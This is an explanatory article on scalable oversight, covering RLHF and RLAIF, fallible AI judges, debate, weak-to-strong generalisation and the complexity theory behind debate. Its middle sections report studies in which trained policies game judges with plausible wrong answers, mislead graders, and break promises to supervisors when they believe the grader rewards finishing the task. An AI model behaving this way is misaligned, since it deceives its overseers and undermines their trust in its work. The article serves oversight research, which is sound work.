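# Checking a fallible AI judge: debate, verifying the verifier and weak-to-strong generalisation

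## The problem of a supervisor that can be wrong

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that asks how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot reliably check themselves. This matters because developers train language models largely on ratings of the models' answers. After a model has learned to predict text, its developers have it answer many requests, a judge rates the answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more frequent. If the judge is regularly wrong about something, the model learns to be wrong about it too. The first judges were people, but more and more of them are now AI models, which also make errors.

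### From verdict to reward

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers train a second model on those comparisons to predict, as a score, how much a person would like a given answer. The model in training, called the policy, then writes new answers. The second model scores them, and a learning algorithm uses the score as a reward, adjusting the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explained that this approach is attractive because the person only has to evaluate the outcome, and the algorithm works out which actions led to it. People can therefore train a model to do things they could not do themselves.

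In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) took people out of part of this procedure. They showed a model a harmful request, two possible answers and a principle from a short written list, and asked which answer was better by that principle. The model's choices replaced human comparisons in training the scoring model, a method they named reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. The reward comes from a model in both RLHF and RLAIF, and the difference is who produces the labels used to train that model.

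RLAIF is much cheaper than collecting human opinions, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes it as a major trend. In many current set-ups, a general-purpose language model simply reads the answer, and its verdict is the reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, think AI development could naturally proceed with each generation of models judging the training of the next. The judge would then routinely be weaker than the policy.

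All of this works as long as the judge can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No person could reliably tell from reading it whether it does what the user asked or is safe to run. Other outputs are hard to judge because they require expertise. Leike and colleagues mention machine code, folded proteins, and the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, whose effects appear long after the judgment is due. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) point out in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* that one could judge an economic policy by waiting several years for the growth figures, but a model would learn very slowly from feedback like that.

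A judge that cannot tell whether an answer is correct still has to give a verdict, and will tend to base it on how the answer looks. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if RLHF raters cannot distinguish true answers from false ones, training produces a model that sounds truthful, whether or not it is.

Averaging more verdicts from a judge mostly removes random errors, but not systematic ones, which the judge repeats on the same kind of case. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists human sources of systematic error, including limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots, and model judges have systematic errors of their own. Kenton and colleagues averaged eight verdicts on every solution in their maths experiments, but a policy that trained against the judge alone still learned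 to collect reward for wrong answers, which is an example of reward hacking. Systematic errors do more harm in reinforcement learning than in ordinary use because training favours whatever scores well, so a mistake that affects very few answers at the start can affect most of them by the end.

### The regress

A second judge could check the first, but it can be wrong too. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe this difficulty in *AI safety via debate*. An answer may have a flaw too subtle for a person to notice, so one might train a model to point flaws out. The person may then be unable to tell whether the reported flaw is real. Another model could look for flaws in the report, but somebody would have to judge those too.

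If a model replaces the human supervisor, the model still has to be checked. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) considers using a reliably aligned model as the evaluator and finds that current training methods do not produce one. The evaluator may have hidden biases, or a more powerful model may exploit it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, describe a potential "dependency trap" in which people want AI help most where expert human judgement is scarce or unreliable, but need human judgement to be confident that the help is good.

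This regress is harmless if each check is easier than the one before it, because the sequence then reaches a question a person can settle. Whether it is harmless therefore depends largely on whether checking a piece of work is easier than producing it.

Checking a solution is sometimes plainly easier than finding one. A courier may spend an afternoon planning a round trip that passes through each of forty villages exactly once, but checking a finished plan takes a minute with a road map and a list of the villages. Leike and colleagues use the mathematical version of this problem to support their assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating is easier than doing. Most computer scientists believe that some problems are harder to solve than to check (the conjecture that the classes P and NP differ), though nobody has proved it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*,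 Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) regard the same assumption as fundamental to any plan for aligning stronger models with weaker ones.

The assumption that checking an answer is easier than producing it fails for some tasks. Leike and colleagues give yes-or-no questions as an exception, because saying "yes" takes no effort, while finding out whether "yes" is right may take as much work as answering the question from scratch. Their solution is to require an explanation as well, which gives the judge something to examine. An explanation is not always enough. In the maths experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the judge had to rule on the final answer, and it could not conclude from a mistake in the working that the answer was wrong. To find out, it might have to solve the problem itself.

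Tasks with many acceptable answers pose a different problem. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains that the producer needs to give only one of them, while the checker has to judge borderline answers correctly. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reviews work reporting that the advantage of checking is fragile when the checker is imperfect, including cases where models appeared better at generating than at verifying.

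### Three proposals

Debate changes the evidence the judge sees. In the zero-sum game that Irving and colleagues designed, two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which the judge picks a winner. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the point where one debater runs out of replies, rather than consider everything relevant to the choice. Each objection can still have flaws, as can the reply to it, but finding them is now the debaters' job. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues proved that a limited judge can decide very hard questions under ideal play, but they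 treat whether the claim holds for any real judge as an open empirical question.

Recursive schemes are meant to produce a better judge. In iterated amplification, proposed by Christiano and colleagues, a person splits a hard question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the results. The model then learns to give the combined answer by itself, and copies of the improved model answer the subquestions in the next round. Leike and colleagues applied a similar idea to evaluation and called it recursive reward modelling. If the policy's task is to write a fantasy novel, for example, reading every draft would take too long, so helper models summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the flow of the prose, and the person uses their work to judge the novel. Each helper has an easier task than writing the novel and has itself learned from human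 judgements.

Weak-to-strong generalisation leaves the judge as it is and concentrates on what a stronger student model learns from its bad labels. Burns and colleagues, at OpenAI, reasoned that a strong model has already learned most of the relevant concepts in pretraining. A model that can write complicated code, for example, probably has some internal representation of whether the code does what the user wanted. The labels then need only indicate which concept the trainers have in mind, and a student that learns to apply that concept may get cases right that its teacher got wrong. The student could equally learn to reproduce the teacher's errors, since it is trained to match the labels. In their 2023 experiments, the students usually did better than their teachers, by margins that varied a good deal with the task.

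All three still rely on a supervisor that can be wrong. The problem is clearest in the recursive schemes, because each helper's mistakes go into the training of the next model. Leike and colleagues left open whether such mistakes grow or die out along the chain. They also warned that if no helper evaluates some aspect of the novel, the policy may do anything with that aspect. Christiano and colleagues got amplification to work on five artificial puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and the model learned almost as fast as it did from true answers. But a hand-written program split up the questions, so the result is not evidence about whether people can split up real ones.

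### Testing without trusting the judge

These methods are meant for tasks where nobody can say what the right answer is, which makes the methods hard to test. Researchers therefore use substitute tasks whose correct answers (the ground truth) they know. They withhold those answers from the judge and from training, and use them only to measure the results.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) developed one version, following an earlier proposal. It is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts use the method under test to try to get reliable work out of the model, without expert help. The experts take part only at the end, to score the result.

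Their own trial was simpler, using existing answer keys in place of experts and only having participants talk with a chatbot. On specialised exam questions, unaided participants got 57% right, the model with its best prompting got 66%, and participants who could talk to the model got 75%. On questions about short stories, where participants had five minutes for about 5,000 words, the figures were 49%, 67% and 77%. Experts scored around 90% or higher on both.

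There are reasons to doubt that this result shows people successfully overseeing a model that knows more than they do. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, which no real overseer would, and Bowman and colleagues dropped one person from each group of five for doing too well without the model. Recchia and colleagues raise a more serious problem. They reanalysed the data and found that, on the exam questions, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. A simple rule, "answer if I know, otherwise accept what the model says", may account for some of the gain. If so, that part of the gain came from people knowing things the model did not, and it will shrink as models improve.

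Other experiments create the gap differently. Michael and colleagues had debaters argue about a story that the judge could not read, except for short quotations the debaters chose to reveal. Burns and colleagues used a small model to teach a large one. Hiding a text is a convenient way to weaken a judge, but it does so by withholding information, and Khan and colleagues acknowledge that future models may outdo their supervisors in other ways too.

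Debate also needs a baseline for comparison. The usual one is consultancy, introduced by Michael and colleagues, in which a single expert argues for one of two answers and the judge asks questions before deciding. The experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half of the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right 50% of the time. Michael and colleagues intended this as a worst case of RLHF, with the same lone, untrustworthy expert but with deception built in. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a user deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the consultancy judge.

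How much a win over consultancy means depends on the variant:

- In double consultancy, which *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used, the judge reads a case for each answer but neither consultant sees the other's. Any further gain from debate must then come from rebuttal.
- In open consultancy the model picks its own side. Recchia and colleagues found even a basic form of this hard to beat reliably.

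In open consultancy, a judge that agrees with everything provides no oversight but can still score well, because today's models are mostly truthful. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) therefore proposes replacing judge accuracy with a measure of how much more reward a model receives for arguing for the true answer than for the false one.

### Performance gap recovered

Many papers report their results as performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between a floor and a ceiling that a method covers:

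$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{score with the method} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Suppose a weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and a strong student model reaches 80% when it trains on true answers but 75% when it trains on the teacher's labels. The student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between 60% and 80%, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.75. A PGR of 0 would mean that the student was no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 would mean that the teacher's errors had not lowered the student's accuracy.

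The formula is the same everywhere, but the floor and ceiling are not.

| Work | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | The weak teacher's own score | The strong model after training on true labels |
| Khan and colleagues | A judge who sees only the question and the two answers | A judge who can read the whole story |
| Kenton and colleagues | The best score from training against the judge without debate | The policy after training on verified answers |

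PGR figures from debate papers and weak-to-strong papers therefore cannot be compared. In the maths experiments of Kenton and colleagues, training against the judge alone reached 72.6% at best, debate reached 74.7% and training on verified answers reached 77.3%. They report a PGR of 45% for debate, using the judge-only result as the floor. The judge model scored 66.7% when it solved the same problems itself. Using that score as the floor, as weak-to-strong papers do, would raise the PGR to about 75%.

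## How AI judges err and how training exploits the errors

A judge's error rate poorly predicts how much harm the judge will do in training, because the harm depends more on whether the errors are random or systematic. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines errors as random if their probability depends only on whether the answer is right or wrong, and as systematic if it also depends on something else, such as the presence of a certain word.

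Suppose a piece of work has a flaw, and each of 8 checks has a probability of 0.3 of catching it. If the checks are independent, the probability that at least one of them catches it is

$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^8 \approx 0.94$$

If all 8 checks instead catch the same 30% of flaws, each check performs as well on its own as before, but together they still catch only 30%. Adding more checks that miss the same flaws would not help.

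Random errors also do fairly little damage in training. If a judge wrongly accepts 20% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 20% of good ones, a good answer earns an average reward of 0.8 and a bad one 0.2. The difference is 0.6, instead of 1 with a perfect judge, so the policy learns more slowly but still learns to prefer good answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on such errors, adds that a policy can learn to trigger a systematic error but not a random one.

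Egashira and colleagues tested how a checker's errors affect training by planting errors in a perfect checker for arithmetic problems. Moderate random noise delayed learning without much affecting the final accuracy. Systematically rejecting right answers in a certain format had the same effect, because the policy learned to avoid that format. Accepting wrong answers was worse. When the checker accepted near misses, almost every answer earned a reward within about 50 training steps, and accuracy levelled off below what a perfect checker achieved. Two keywords were also tested, with the checker accepting any answer that contained the chosen word. Accuracy levelled off with one keyword, but with the other the policy learned a style of answer in which it made up results, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

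The error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer could make accuracy collapse, while accepting them on both sides led only to a plateau, despite the higher error rate.

### Wrong answers that look right

Model judges have systematic errors even when no one plants them. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small open model, Qwen3-4B, answer grade-school maths problems and then judge its own answers without an answer key. Zhou used the verdicts to train the model, and used a hidden key only to measure accuracy. Over two rounds of training, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were correct stayed at about 0.20.

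As a control, Zhou used the same algorithm and data but rewarded agreement with the answer key. Accuracy rose by about three points and the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy did not widen, so the inflated pass rate came from using the judge's verdict as the reward.

The new wrong answers also fooled judges that had played no part in the training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
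|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own model) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from the run in which the panel did best. Over three runs, it accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers after training. The panel was already a poor filter before training, and training weakened it further. Using the panel's verdict as the reward did more damage, raising the panel's acceptance of wrong answers from 41% to 73%. Acceptance by Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

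According to Zhou, a judge that sees an answer rates how plausible it looks rather than whether it is correct. Different models rate much the same answers as plausible, so a policy that learns to convince one judge partly convinces the others. Changing how the judges' votes are counted doesn't help if every judge is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it looks.

The best evidence for this is that the judge, Qwen3-4B, solved 93% of the maths problems when it worked on them alone. When Zhou told it to recompute the answer before ruling, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers in a sample of problems. When it had to write down its own answer first, with the policy's answer still in view, it accepted 1.2%. A judge that works independently and accepts only answers that exactly match its own will pass a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so it cannot pass wrong answers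 more often than it makes mistakes.

Having the judge write its own solution first requires a judge that can solve the problem and answers that can be compared exactly. On programming tasks, this remedy made the smallest judge worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The remedy fails on work the judge could not do, which is largely what scalable oversight is about.

The size of the effect also depends on the set-up. Zhou suppressed the policy's reasoning in the main experiment to keep its accuracy low. With reasoning allowed, accuracy was between 76% and 88%, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy was only about 9 to 13 percentage points. The gap cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so the danger is greatest on tasks the policy often gets wrong. Even on those tasks, the inflation does not always occur. In a repeat with Gemma as both policy and judge, it appeared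 in three of five runs.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Using models from several companies as judges would solve the problem if they made different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far this is true for nine models from seven families. The judges had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. A standard formula from survey statistics converts $n$ correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

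$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

Here $\bar{\rho}$, the average correlation between two judges' errors, was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. With two independent checks, the earlier calculation gives a 51% chance of catching a flaw, not 94%.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items; if their errors had been independent, the expected number was less than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual weaknesses would have reached about 94%, and found that more sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap. People also disagree about many of these sentence pairs, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

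Other tasks give similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. But in *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product labels for online shops, the panel beat every individual judge, even though it was worth only about 2.6 independent votes. The judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a judge from a new family helps more than adding another version of the same model.

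Models' errors appear to overlap more as the models improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models on multiple-choice questions. Two very accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so they adjusted for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. The remaining agreement was higher among more capable models, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.

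Goel and colleagues found that judges also favour models that resemble them. One large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, against 67% for a larger Llama model, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Across nine judges and 39 models, similarity predicted higher marks even after controlling for accuracy. These are correlations, and nobody has yet shown that making a model less similar to its judge, without changing its abilities, lowers its marks. Still, they undermine the assumption that a checker is independent because another company made it. A second model may also be more likely to share a model's mistakes by the time people can no longer find those mistakes themselves.

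### What a stronger judge fixes

A more accurate judge reduces the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies to answer open-ended medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and the reward depended on which criteria the judge marked as met. They compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b, and used three frontier models from different companies as a reference panel. At regular intervals they took the criteria that the judge newly credited and measured what share, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

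With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend. The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong judge, but both made the same kinds of error in nearly the same proportions. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, treated an implied point as stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one.

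The rubric was also a source of error. When the panel used it to compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge against the original model's, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. They rated the trained policy's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and little of it penalised errors or padding, so even a judge that applied such a rubric perfectly would reward the wrong thing. The panel is made up of models and may have its own blind spots, though its members agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other.

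Letting the judge reason before scoring has a less reassuring result. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated gpt-oss-120b, the strong judge in the rubric study, as a gold standard. They trained smaller models to imitate its scores, then used them as judges to train policies. Some of these judges scored immediately and others reasoned first.

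Policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually got nearly perfect scores from their own judge while their scores from the gold-standard judge fell. Larger non-reasoning judges only delayed this. With reasoning judges, the gold-standard scores kept rising, but when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the policies had learned to produce text that misled judges into giving high marks. One policy consistently declined to do the task and still scored well. It also misled GPT-4.1, the judge for a public benchmark, and beat the comparison model there about 90% of the time in creative writing. Rewriting the gold-standard judge's instructions to guard against the pattern did not stop it.

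Ordinary tests of the judges did not predict this. On a fixed set of answers, a non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters agreed with the gold standard slightly better than a reasoning judge with 4 billion (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement), yet the two had very different effects in training. A fixed test set contains few of the answers that a policy finds by searching for high scores. The experiment also used the gold-standard judge to measure success, so only reading the outputs revealed that this judge had failed.

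### When true labels correct the drift

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, explain mathematically how reward can rise while correctness falls. Let $p$ be the share of answers the judge accepts and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. They assume that the judge accepts every correct answer, so the share of answers that are correct is $p(1-q)$. If $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while $q$ rises from 0.2 to 0.6, reward nearly doubles but correct answers fall from 40% to 36%. Writing $\dot p$ and $\dot q$ for rates of change, correctness falls during training whenever

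$$p\,\dot{q} > (1-q)\,\dot{p}$$

The left side is the loss from a larger share of accepted answers being wrong, and the right side is the gain from the judge accepting more answers. Training rewards wrong answers that the judge accepts in proportion to how common they already are, so an increase in these answers can lead to further increases. In a simple simulation, correctness improved when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, improved and then declined at 30%, and declined throughout at 50%.

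The training record cannot show whether this is happening. Suppose the judge gives identical verdicts in two cases, one where every accepted answer is correct and one where some are wrong. Training will proceed identically in both and leave the same record. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor using only this record can tell the cases apart, and that no correction based on it can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct answers. More verdicts from the same judge don't change this. The proof does not apply to a monitor that has another source of knowledge about what a correct answer looks like.

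An audit reveals whether an answer the judge accepted is really correct. The method makes answers that failed an audit less likely, and adjusts each update so that the overall acceptance rate keeps growing as fast as before. Probability taken from accepted errors must then go to correct answers. This works if the audited errors are representative of the errors the policy makes, and if the correction is strong enough to outweigh the judge's reward.

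In one experiment, a small language model was trained with a checker that looked at only part of each answer. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of accepted answers raised it to 95.2%. The task was artificial, with a hint in every prompt that made the exploit easy to find, and the audits were never wrong. The result is encouraging for work where a reliable verdict is possible but takes a lot of time or money, and less so for work where nobody can give one.

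### Policies that learn what the judge wants

A policy may learn to work out what the judge rewards and do that, which is more general than learning the judge's particular errors. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because, when the judge rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking policy behaves identically to one that does what they intend.

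The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed about the judge, or grader. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents claimed that the grader rewarded one thing and OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite, while the other copy's documents swapped the two. A difference in behaviour between the copies showed whose preference influenced the model more. They tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model this way, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

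In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. An early version broke it 40% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. In 14 coding tests about harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use, the models also increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Their choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership, so later versions were not simply more responsive to whatever the documents claimed.

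The evidence for a rise during training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. If the finding holds more widely, good behaviour under a judge is weaker evidence of trustworthiness than it seems. The late o3 version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so a test under only that condition would have made it look trustworthy.

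## How debate lets a limited judge decide hard questions

A policy trained against a lone judge benefits from every error the judge misses, so debate adds a second model that is rewarded for pointing those errors out. Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, to work out how far this could extend the range of questions a judge can decide.

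### The rules

Both debaters see the question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, before the judge picks a winner. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) defines the first debater's expected reward as $p$, the probability that the judge picks that debater, and the opponent's as $1-p$. The two rewards always add up to 1, so the debaters cannot both gain by agreeing on a lie. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both seemed honest, but saw that the two could then tell matching lies and both be rewarded.

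Neither debater has to lie, and both may give the same answer. Experimenters usually assign one of them a wrong answer to see whether the honest debater wins. A debater loses if even one of their points is refuted or if they change their argument. If Alice had switched from Alaska to Hawaii after Bob proposed Bali, she would have lost, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. These rules keep the debaters on a single line of argument, so the debate can be short.

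A person with a hard decision to make could listen to two models debate and then decide. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes the 2018 debate proposal as a way to get advice safely from very capable systems. But the proposal is also a way to train models. One model argues both sides, a procedure called self-play that had already produced superhuman Go and chess programs, and the judge's verdicts determine its reward. After training, developers can skip the debate and use the model's opening answer. The hope is that training will have taught the model to give answers that survive attack.

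As in RLHF, a second model can learn to predict the human verdicts and then judge most of the debates. Irving and colleagues expected that this model could be less capable than the debaters, because they assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. The judge in debate training may therefore be a fallible AI too.

### Adding up a table

Suppose a judge must decide what the 1,024 numbers in a table add up to. The judge has time to look up one number but not to add them all. Alice, who is honest, says the total is 51,300, and Bob says it is 51,400.

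Each debater now gives one subtotal for the first 512 numbers and another for the last 512. Alice gives 25,900 and 25,400. Bob's subtotals must add up to 51,400, or the judge will see that he has contradicted himself, so at least one of them must be wrong. Suppose he gives 25,900 and 25,500. The debaters agree about the first half, so they drop it and split the second half into two groups of 256. Bob's sum for that half is 100 too high, so at least one of his new subtotals must also be wrong. He could put an error of 50 in each group, but then the debaters could pursue either group.

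The groups shrink to 128 numbers, then 64, and so on. After the tenth halving, the debaters disagree about a single number, which Alice says is 37 and Bob says is 137. The judge looks it up and finds 37. The judge needs only twenty additions to check that the subtotals are consistent, compared with 1,023 to add up the whole table. A table of about a million numbers would take only ten more halvings.

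Bob loses because Alice knows the subtotals and can tell which half contains his error. If she knew only that his total was wrong, she would have to guess which half to pursue each time. If the whole error were in one number, her chance of reaching it would then be $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024, the same as if she picked a number from the table at random.

Irving and colleagues used the same method to count the prime numbers in a huge range, with the judge testing a single number at the end. The method also applies to disputes that are not about arithmetic. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), one debater writes a large change to a program and the other reviews it. The reviewer objects that a function returns the wrong value, then that one step in the function relies on a library that does not behave as the first debater claims.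 The first debater cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version, so the judge only has to find out which version is installed.

### From a single proof to a debate

Complexity theorists often treat a computation as feasible if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or cube. The class P consists of the problems a polynomial-time judge can solve without help.

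A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that such a judge can check. The Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. There are far too many groups of 300 to try them all, and nobody knows a much faster method. But given a list of 300 names, the judge can confirm that they are all friends by checking 44,850 pairs.

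Now suppose Alice claims that the largest such group has exactly 300 members. She can list the 300, but she may have no short proof that a larger group doesn't exist. With an opponent, she doesn't need one. If there is a group of 301, Bob can win by naming it, and if there isn't, he has no winning reply. Alice's claim is that *there is* a group $x$ such that *for all* groups $y$ the judge's check comes out in her favour:

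$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q,x,y)$$

Here $q$ is the question and $H$ is the check, in this case that $x$ consists of 300 mutual friends and $y$ does not consist of 301. Each further move in a debate adds another "there is" or "for all", and the judge can decide harder questions:

| What the judge sees | Form of the question | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | $H(q)$ | P |
| One proof | $\exists x\, H(q,x)$ | NP |
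| A claim and one reply | $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$ | Second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| A number of moves that grows polynomially with the question | $\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \ldots H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)$ | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding whether Black can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. Black can if there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on until Black wins. A computer could search the lines of play one at a time, reusing the same memory for each, but this would take an extremely long time. A novice who watched two perfect players play one game could get the same answer by counting the score.

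Irving and colleagues proved that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge who reaches the right answer when both debaters play optimally in a debate of polynomially many moves. This includes problems that don't look like games, because the debaters can find a mistake in a long computation by repeatedly halving it. A computation that uses little memory can still run for an exponential number of steps. Alice states what the memory contains at the halfway point, and Bob says which half has the mistake. They repeat this on the half Bob picks, and after thirty rounds they have narrowed a billion steps down to one, which the judge can check. Complexity theorists had been studying arguments between opponents with unlimited computing power since 1981, and Irving and colleagues applied that mathematics to supervising AI.

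A single untrusted prover can also let a judge decide any problem in PSPACE, provided the judge can toss coins and ask unpredictable questions. This result is called IP = PSPACE. But its proof does not relativise, as Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) mentions, so it can fail when the computation consults a black box. Nobody can write out human judgement as a formula, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues model it as a black box in their prover-estimator paper. Halving still works with a black box, because the judge can consult it about the one step still in dispute.

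Iterated amplification, in which a person combines a model's answers to subquestions, also reaches PSPACE, but it can need more levels of subquestions than a debate needs moves. If the person can only compare two holiday destinations at a time, finding the best of 1,024 takes ten levels of comparisons. A debate takes two moves. Alice names a destination, and Bob wins if he can name a better one.

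How much debate adds in theory depends partly on whether P and NP differ. If P = NP, a polynomial-time judge could in principle decide alone anything that a debate with a fixed number of moves could settle. The question was still open on 3 December 2026, according to Computational Complexity. By then, AI systems had refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how hard NP problems are, and proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the refutation had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% and the proof had raised it to 96%.

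### How much the judge has to read

A debate of polynomial length could still be far too long for a person to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's effort by Debate Query Complexity (DQC). This is the smallest number of bits the judge must read from the question and the transcript for the honest debater to be able to force the right verdict. The transcript can be any length.

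Their method is cross-examination. Picture a computation as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each turn two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her work or names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. If her final answer is wrong, there must be such a gate, because correct gates all the way through would have produced the correct answer. Naming one gate among $s$ takes $\log_2 s$ bits. The judge reads those, then reads the output Alice gave for that gate and its two inputs, and checks whether they fit:

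$$\text{DQC} \le \log_2 s + 3$$

For a circuit of a million gates, that is about 23 bits.

The same trick reduces how much the judge must read in any debate. In the original version, the judge reads the transcript and performs a polynomial-time calculation to decide who wins. Alice can write out that calculation as well, and Bob can challenge one gate in it. For a question of $n$ bits, the calculation needs at most about $n^c$ gates for some constant $c$, so identifying the challenged gate takes about $\log_2 n^c = c \log_2 n$ bits. The judge therefore reads $O(\log n)$ bits, meaning at most a constant multiple of $\log n$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved the converse, so the questions that a judge can decide by reading $O(\log n)$ bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a version of PSPACE that allows some fixed advice for each length of question.

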